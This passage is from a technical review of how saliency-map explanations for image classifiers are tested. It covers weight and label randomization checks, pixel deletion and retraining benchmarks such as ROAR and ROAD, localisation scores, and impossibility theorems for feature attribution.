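The re-encodings and attacks described so far change the map but not the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues tested the reverse case. They destroyed what a network had learned, which made its predictions worthless, and found that some of the most popular kinds of map hardly changed.

### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues made a saliency map of an image with a trained network, then replaced the weights in the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and made the map again. They continued down the network one layer at a time until no trained weights were left, a procedure they call cascading randomization. In a variant, they randomized a single layer and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

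The ImageNet tests used Inception v3, which ranked the correct label among its top five classes for 93.9 per cent of test images. The cascade randomized its layers block by block, in 17 steps. Other tests used two small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. One was a convolutional network with 99.2 per cent test accuracy, and the other had two hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units and reached 98.7 per cent. The random weights were drawn from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

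The other test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained each network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of those images. A network can only do this by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels. In their example, the images are CT scans and the labels are diagnoses. If a map stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it can't have been explaining how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

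They compared maps using the rank correlation between pixels, once with the signs kept and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they added two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches, and the other correlates edge directions in the two maps. As a check, they compared real maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures were close to 0.

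### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same at every stage of the cascade, on every network and dataset, and when the researchers randomized any single layer. For one X-ray, taken from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, the Guided Backpropagation map from a trained network was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

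The evidence that Grad-CAM passed the test is mixed. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of Guided Backpropagation, so it would also have failed if judged by SSIM alone.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, whether the maps changed depended on the measure. In their maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after the researchers had randomized several blocks. SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. This means the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it.

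Training on shuffled labels gave similar results. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat but still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input kept the digit's shape, though many of the signs changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these last maps for legitimate ones, although the network had only memorised random labels.

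### Why the picture shows through

For gradient times input, a row of five pixels is enough to explain the result. Take the pixel values (0, 0, 0, 5, 9), a dark background with a bright stroke, and multiply them by two unrelated random gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| First gradient | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
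| First map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | −4.5 |
| Second gradient | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second map | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 3.6 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 if the signs are dropped, because both maps rank the pixels in the same order, and −1 if the signs are kept. Another pair of random gradients might swap the order of the two bright pixels, but the correlation of absolute values would still be 0.875, because the three black pixels always come last. The signs behave like coin tosses, so the signed correlation averages zero over many pairs. The effect is strongest for images with a lot of black, such as MNIST digits.

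Integrated Gradients has the same weakness because it multiplies by the distance from the baseline. For a linear model with weights w, the gradient is w at every point on the path, so the map is

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot w$$

Adebayo and colleagues print half this value, but the standard definition gives no factor of ½, and including one would violate completeness. The slip doesn't affect their argument. When w is random, the plain gradient is white noise and Integrated Gradients is a noisy copy of the image.

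Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the surviving structure comes from this multiplication. They ran the cascade on an Inception network, computing Integrated Gradients with and without the factor (x − x′). Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the ordinary version. They then ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the randomization began. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the researchers add up the importances over that list to get one value per word, so positive and negative values cancel and little of the input's structure is left. They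 recommend making every map both with and without the factor, although the version without it does not satisfy completeness.

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so its failure needs another explanation. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that under certain conditions its maps stay the same when the weights are random, because the method partly reconstructs the image. A network with one hidden layer and random weights shows how this can happen. Let w_i be the weights from the image x to hidden unit i, and v_i the weight from that unit to the logit. The Guided Backpropagation map is then

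$$\sum_i v_i \,\mathbf{1}[v_i > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot x > 0]\; w_i$$

The second bracket keeps only the units whose weights resemble the image more than its negative. If the weights point in all directions equally often, the parts of the w_i unrelated to x cancel in the sum and the parts along x add up, so the total is roughly a multiple of x. The plain gradient lacks the first bracket, so about half its terms have a negative v_i. The parts along x then cancel too, leaving noise. The first bracket, which makes Guided Backpropagation's pictures crisp, therefore also makes them resemble the input image. In a convolutional network, the same sum arises for each small patch. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) reports similar failures for many other methods that modify the backward pass.

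Convolution also tends to bring out edges. Adebayo and colleagues studied a network that slides a single filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that reach it through active units. As an illustration, take a filter that computes 2 × (left neighbour) − 2 × (pixel) + (right neighbour), and slide it along a row that changes from dark to bright:

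1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5

In the flat parts every unit is active, and the gradient is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. At the first bright pixel, the filter gives 2 − 10 + 5 = −3, so the ReLU switches that unit off. Its three weights then drop out of the sums for the neighbouring pixels, and the gradient along the row becomes

1, 1, 1, −1, 3, 0, 1, 1

The edge stands out, although this filter has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in networks with many layers, but they didn't prove it.

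The researchers also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a classifier nor training data. The maps looked very similar to the edge detector's output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. When the researchers blacked out everything in the image except its edges, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same. Edges often fall on the object that a classifier names, so a person who expects the classifier to look at a bird will see the bird's outline in the map and take it as confirmation.

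### Signs, tasks and networks

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in 2018 to an early version of this work. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two showed Integrated Gradients passes the cascade if the comparison keeps the signs. The published results of Adebayo and colleagues agree, so the dispute is over which comparison matters. Signs are part of what Integrated Gradients computes, and a program that reads the numbers would detect the change. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned with people looking at heatmaps of absolute values, who would not see it.

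Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the result. An MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else. A correct map of a trained network marks the digit, and a correct map of a random network may mark it too, since there is nothing else to respond to. Two similar maps then reveal nothing about the saliency method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem. In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the researchers use for the test. The standard correction is to average over tasks:

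$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[h(x; f_t) - h(x; f_{\text{rand}})\big]$$

Here h is the map, f_t is a network trained on task t, and f_rand is a random one. A method is insensitive to the model only if this average difference is zero.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On a whole digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the addition, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Each network's map marked the object relevant to its task. In the third, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always that of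 the photograph from one group of five classes, which included espresso. They adapted an existing network to this task, with about 77 per cent accuracy. Its maps marked only the espresso, while those of a random network and the unadapted network marked both photographs. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these tasks.

An edge detector would have produced the same picture for every network, so these results show that Guided Backpropagation does more than detect edges. But the evidence is example maps judged by eye, and Yona and Greenfeld accept that the method's maps barely change on ordinary MNIST. Someone who uses the method on an ordinary photograph still can't tell how much of the outline comes from the network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the methods people want to compare.

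In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) conclude that the outcome of the randomization test depends more on the detector, the network that finds and names the objects in a photograph, than on the saliency method. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors, and scored how much the maps changed under full randomization by judging 15 images by eye. All four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients got 5 points with or without SmoothGrad, but Guided Backpropagation got only 1. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation blocks nothing there and behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized network covered the maps with a checkerboard pattern, which kept the SSIM high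 even as the pattern moved across the image.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation change little when the model's weights are randomized, which counts against both methods in the randomization test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked as important, these two methods predicted the drop in the network's output better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did. Blurring tests have weaknesses too, but the two tests ranked the methods so differently that Binder and colleagues looked for faults in the randomization test.

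They found one in SSIM. For two matching patches A and B, it is the product of two fractions. One compares the patches' means, and the other is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where cov is the covariance, var the variance and c a constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is zero on average, and this fraction shrinks to c/(c + var(A) + var(B)), which is close to zero when the maps vary strongly. Binder and colleagues prove that, with the patch means fixed and no negative covariances, no map can be expected to score lower than an uncorrelated one. In this test a low score counts as good, so a map of pure static does as well as possible. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, and some of their success may come from that noise.

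The cascade also removes less than it seems to, because while the lower layers are still trained, features they don't respond to can't affect the layers above. Binder and colleagues randomized a VGG-16 network above its twelfth layer and made maps with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. The maps showed the surface of a lake and a lawn as unimportant both before and after randomization, because the trained lower layers barely responded to uniform surfaces. A faithful method must show this, so its maps after randomization must partly resemble those from before.

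Regions with high activations also tend to remain prominent after randomization. Suppose the last trained layer has two equally large groups of units, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A random layer above them multiplies each activation by a random weight and adds up the products. Binder and colleagues proved that if the first group's total is positive, the chance that the second group's total exceeds it is at most about 3 per cent. The strongly activated regions therefore usually still dominate the randomized output, and for many methods they also dominate the map.

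Randomizing a layer has little effect on the output of some networks. A residual network, or ResNet, contains skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the next few layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their old values. The network was still computing much the same thing, so an unchanged saliency map was correct.

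These arguments make it unreasonable to expect a completely new map at every step. They explain less well why Guided Backpropagation still produced the same map at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer was left. Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, but they object to ranking methods by the size of the change and recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check.

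### What a pass and a fail establish

A failed test shows that a map contains little information about whatever the experimenter randomized. Such a map can't help a developer find a fault in the weights, because it would look much the same without the fault. This conclusion holds only if the randomization changed the network's output and the correct maps for the trained and random networks would differ on the images tested. It also applies only to the comparison used, since a map can fail when the signs of its values are ignored and pass when they are kept. Adebayo and colleagues add that a map that doesn't depend on the weights might still reflect the network's architecture, which could be useful to someone who only wants to know about that.

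Passing a test establishes much less than failing one. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and displayed the resulting static would pass, because new weights give new static, but it would explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

### How researchers use the tests now

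Recent papers often run the weight test on their own methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes soft masks that resemble the output of an edge detector, which raises the question of whether they depend on the network's weights. They clearly do, since on 100 ImageNet images, the masks from a trained and a fully randomized network had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected shared about 4 per cent of their combined area. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains weather forecasts made by networks that work on graphs instead of images. In its tests, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did fairly well under full randomization, so their poor record on photographs doesn't carry over to every kind of data.

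Different similarity measures can give conflicting results for the same map. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps by their cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. After full randomization, the paper's built-in map had a cosine of 0.963 with the original, so it seemed to have failed. But the rank correlation across image patches was negative, and the two maps shared only 10.9 per cent of their top tenth, where chance would give 10 per cent. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine even when they rank patches differently. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.5.

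Intermediate values are harder to interpret. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) applied the cascade to a network that steers a car. The rank correlation with the original map fell from 1.00 to a low of 0.44 and ended at 0.56 when all the weights were random. The paper concludes that the map depends substantially on the trained weights and attributes the remaining similarity to the geometry of the input. That is a reasonable reading, but the final correlation of 0.56 also means that a good part of the map doesn't depend on what the network learned.

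*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the test as a graded score, which Binder and colleagues warned against. It randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. Under this formula, a map with every sign reversed counts as unchanged, and random noise scores close to the maximum.

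*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) rewrites a trained network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights, then makes saliency maps from these. SplitLRP, the version based on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, clearly failed when the last three layers of VGG16 were randomized. Its maps had a signed rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, and the edge measure gave about 0.99. Only SSIM showed a difference, at 0.45 to 0.56. The SplitCAM and SplitGrad maps changed much more. SplitLRP did well on some of the paper's other measures, including stability under small changes to the image.

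Zimmermann and Loho attribute SplitLRP's insensitivity to its non-negative weights, which make signals explode in size until changes in the last layers hardly matter. Repeated multiplication by positive numbers also erases differences in direction, as a small example shows. Suppose each step backwards through the network multiplies the signal by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A signal of (1, 0) from the top becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). A signal of (0, 1) becomes (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). After three steps the two results are almost proportional, although the signals at the top were orthogonal. If the matrix had negative weights, the difference could have remained.

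*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) asks whether the insensitivity arises in the backward calculation or only in the final picture. It treats that calculation as a set of paths from the output back to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures the distance between the path distributions of two networks:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

where Π_A(ζ) and Π_B(ζ) are the probabilities of path ζ in the two networks. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. On a vision transformer, a map from one variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation kept a rank correlation of 0.454 under full randomization, the highest of any method the paper tested. But H had risen at the first randomized layer and levelled off near the distance between two networks with entirely random weights. So the paths did change, and the information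 was lost when their contributions were added up at each pixel. The paper accepts that the map itself still fails the test.

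## Whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the model uses

A map can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify every image region that substantially influences the model's output, and no other region. If a map meets this standard, changing the marked pixels should change the output a lot, and changing the rest should change it little. Most faithfulness tests make such changes and measure the effect on the output. They differ in what they replace removed pixels with and in whether they retrain the network afterwards.

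### Deleting and inserting pixels

*RISE* (2018) proposed two scores that researchers still use. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image, most important first, and records the probability of the class as it goes. For the insertion score, it starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$A = \int_0^1 P_c\big(x_{(t)}\big)\, dt$$

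where x_(t) is the image after the program has removed or added a fraction t of the pixels. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a program removes the pixels of a gazelle photograph in four equal steps, starting with those a saliency map ranks highest. With one map, the probability of "gazelle" goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the curve is 0.25. With another, it goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the area is 0.55. The deletion score favours the first map because removing its top-ranked pixels lowered the probability more.

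*RISE* argued that people can't judge whether an explanation has found the true cause of a decision, so a score that doesn't involve them is more suitable. But according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion score favours sharp maps, while the insertion score favours spread-out maps, because these add useful secondary detail early. The paper prefers deletion, which starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one.

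Deletion also soon produces unrealistic images, as Sundararajan and colleagues had objected. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each picture with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar. A steep deletion curve may therefore show little about the map.

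### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues based their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), on this observation. They made a saliency map for every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. A better map should make accuracy fall further. They tested 18 ways of making maps on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. For comparison, they also removed random pixels and the pixels picked out by an edge detector.

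The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal, on every dataset and at every level. They did no better than the edge detector either. SmoothGrad didn't help, although it needs many times the computation. Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. For a pixel with gradient g,

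$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathrm{E}[g^2] - (\mathrm{E}[g])^2$$

so the two nearly agree wherever the average gradient is small. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. They couldn't say why this happened or why it helped.

ROAR tests new networks, although the maps were meant to explain the original one. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have held the same information.

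Hooker and colleagues supported ROAR with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, removing those twelve quickly ruined the model's accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, which it is if the goal is to find the features that carry information about the label, but not if the goal is to find the features the trained model uses. All 16 features contained shared noise, and a least-squares model uses the uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the others.

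Three inputs are enough to show the difference. Let z decide the class and let η be noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + 2\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A model that computes x₁ − x₃ recovers z exactly but fails without x₃. If an experimenter removes x₃ and retrains, the new model can compute 2x₁ − x₂, which also equals z. Accuracy then stays the same, so x₃ counts as unimportant under ROAR. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels hold information about the class that the other pixels lack, which depends more on the data than on the original network.

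### Filling the holes

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified another problem: the holes themselves can reveal the class. For example, the task might be to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the experimenter paints over it. A retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the paint, so accuracy doesn't drop and the good map gets a bad score.

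To measure the effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white pictures showing only which pixels a map had selected. On CIFAR-10, this network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

They describe the problem with mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after removal, then

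$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how well a retrained network can perform. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The last term cancels the second only if the mask is hard to infer from the altered picture. When every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is easy to infer, so the last term is close to zero and the left side includes all the information in the mask's shape.

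To disguise the removed pixels, Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the equations are solved together. Rong and colleagues then ranked eight methods in several ways and compared the rankings. They tested removing the most important pixels first and also removing the least important first, in which case accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

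| Rank correlation between | One fixed colour | Filled in from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the order of removal determined which method scored best. When the holes were disguised, the rankings mostly agreed, and retraining made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it. They call the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). It uses the original network and took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

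ROAD also reversed a result for SmoothGrad. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients did worse than Integrated Gradients alone. In ROAD, the combination ranked first among the variants of Integrated Gradients, whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues used different data, mainly the small CIFAR-10 pictures, but on those same pictures the combination had ranked last when the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour.

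*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the blurriness of a saliency map distorts its score in ROAD as well as in ROAR. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method in ROAR on CIFAR-10, so the researchers smoothed their maps, and the gap closed. Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the network. The score probably improved because neighbouring pixels are so alike, with a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, that a network can guess a single missing pixel from those around it. Removing a solid patch therefore destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

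Vision transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal. Their patches exchange information through a step called attention, and software can block a patch from that step without putting anything in its place. Poolpol and colleagues compared this attention masking with three ways of painting over patches, on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The deletion scores of some of their maps were as follows, with lower scores better:

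| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over positions. With black patches, hardly any map beat a random one, probably because the black was darker than anything in the scans and disrupted the model wherever it appeared. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat the random map by 0.176.

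Which of the two leading methods scored better depended on what replaced the deleted pixels, but the differences between them were well within the confidence intervals. More importantly, the replacement also affected whether a method beat chance. The choice of which classes to explain mattered as much, because Grad-CAM explains one class, while some attention maps are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes to make the comparison fair, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random score of 0.512. The study covers one model, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly.

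### Maps that land on the object

Many studies compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object rather than removing pixels. This measures plausibility, the agreement between an explanation and what a person expects to see. Suppose a classifier recognises gazelles by the grass they stand on. A faithful map would mark the grass and score zero for overlap with the gazelle, while a map that marked the gazelle would get a perfect score despite missing the classifier's reliance on grass. The comparison can test faithfulness only when the experimenter already knows that the model relies on the object.

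*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* uses such outlines to test whether larger networks have better maps, comparing eleven networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters. One of its scores, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of a map's K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains. A random ranking would score about the same as the fraction of the picture that the outline covers.

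Many of the results are weak by that standard. On photographs of cats and dogs, where the outlines cover 29.7 per cent of the picture on average, plain gradient maps scored between 0.32 and 0.37. Grad-CAM scored highest, at 0.458. On chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, the outlines cover only 1.4 per cent, and all five methods scored between 0.009 and 0.033. Yet the best networks ranked a diseased X-ray above a healthy one about 87 per cent of the time. The score doesn't show whether the networks were using something outside the outlined area or the maps were wrong.

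Larger networks did not consistently produce more plausible maps. On X-rays of COVID patients, for example, the largest ResNet beat the smaller ones in only two of ten comparisons. This result leaves open whether the maps of larger networks are more faithful.

A map's score also depends on how the object is marked. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. The popular Pointing Game counts a hit when the map's brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes cover 59 per cent of the picture on average, so a random pixel hits more than half the time. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks. When the researchers measured the share of the map's total importance that fell inside the exact outline, Grad-CAM scored between 0.51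 and 0.60 on those three networks, where a random map would score 0.18. By that measure, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

Nishankar and colleagues mainly tested whether methods that do well on convolutional networks also do well on transformers, and found that they often don't. In the Pointing Game, Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that takes less compute. A random point scored higher, at 0.61. The rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.35 over all pairs of networks, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The networks also differ in size, so the results don't show that every difference is due to the type of network.

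The study also used a test closer to faithfulness, called faithfulness correlation, which alters small random sets of features and checks whether the output changes most when the map gives those features high importance. The average scores all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Each alteration covered 224 features, less than half a per cent of the picture, which may be too few to change the output meaningfully. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, which are close to the defaults in a widely used software package. In a related test that removes pixels step by step, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT-S.

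### What an attribution cannot reveal

These experiments don't rule out a better method that would pass every test. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods can't be relied on for a common kind of question. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP divides credit by averaging over orders, as the Shapley-Shubik method does, and usually uses the training data as its baseline.

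The theorems cover every method that has completeness and linearity. Completeness here allows a whole distribution μ of baselines instead of a single one, with Φ for the attributions:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathrm{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

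The question is how the output would change if one feature changed by up to some amount δ. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, or a doctor might ask whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

A model with one input and a baseline of 0 shows the difficulty. With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(0). Consider three functions at x = 1:

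| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope just below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then rises to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The straight line and the function that peaks at 2 have the same attribution, but lowering the input slightly lowers the output of the straight line and raises the output of the other function. The straight line and the function that dips to 0.5 are identical between 0.5 and 1, but the input gets full credit in the first and none in the second. The attribution depends on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from anything the user asked about.

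Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour in the neighbourhood the user asks about and any number φ, a sufficiently rich class of models contains a model with that behaviour whose attribution for the feature is exactly φ. The baseline must have some weight outside the neighbourhood. The class must also contain models that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

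It follows that no rule for reading attributions can reliably separate two kinds of local behaviour. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of answering correctly for models of one kind, and sensitivity the same for the other kind. For every rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, treating entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patient survival.

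A worst-case guarantee may be too strict a requirement, since models aren't trained to fool their users. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the curves f(x) = axⁿ − x with a random a, and put the chance that the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent. For n = 2 and baseline values with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the chance is about 30 per cent. But the chance depends heavily on the baseline, and is only about 3 per cent for a single baseline of 0.72, which meets the condition they give.

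They also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time in 20 examples, by up to a tenth of the feature's range, and compared the network's true response with the attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, sometimes did better on simple tables of data. On images, every method was close to guessing. But each image feature was a single pixel, which seldom affects a classification much, so the image experiment is weak evidence about large regions. The theorem does extend to groups of features.

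### Correlated features and retrained models

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a manuscript of May 2026, the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that the attributions add up.

Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income in a loan model. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, which leaves only a tie. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the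 attributions of 25 or more models and reporting any ties.

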